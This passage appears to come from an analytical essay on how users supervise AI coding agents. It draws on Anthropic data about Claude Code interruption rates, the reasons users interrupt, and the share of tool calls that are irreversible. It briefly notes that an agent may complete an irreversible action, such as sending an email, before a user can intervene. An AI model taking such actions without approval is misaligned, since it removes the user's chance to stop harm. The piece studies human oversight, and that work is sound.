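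The increase in interruptions per turn may also disappear when measured per action. Anthropic's expertise study found about five actions per instruction for novices and 12 for experts. If the same numbers applied to newer and experienced Claude Code users, newer users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, since expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. But it shows that more interruptions per turn don't prove closer supervision.

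The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the product, or lost work because of it, had probably left by then. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% did when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

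Watching a coding agent and interrupting it works well when it is slowly building the wrong thing, but an agent may finish an irreversible action, such as sending an email, before the user reacts.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for prompts about them to be bearable. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its developer service were irreversible. A product that asked for approval only for those would interrupt users about 8 times per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 for Kiro. However, it would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably. Anthropic's estimate also depends on Claude's judgement of each call.
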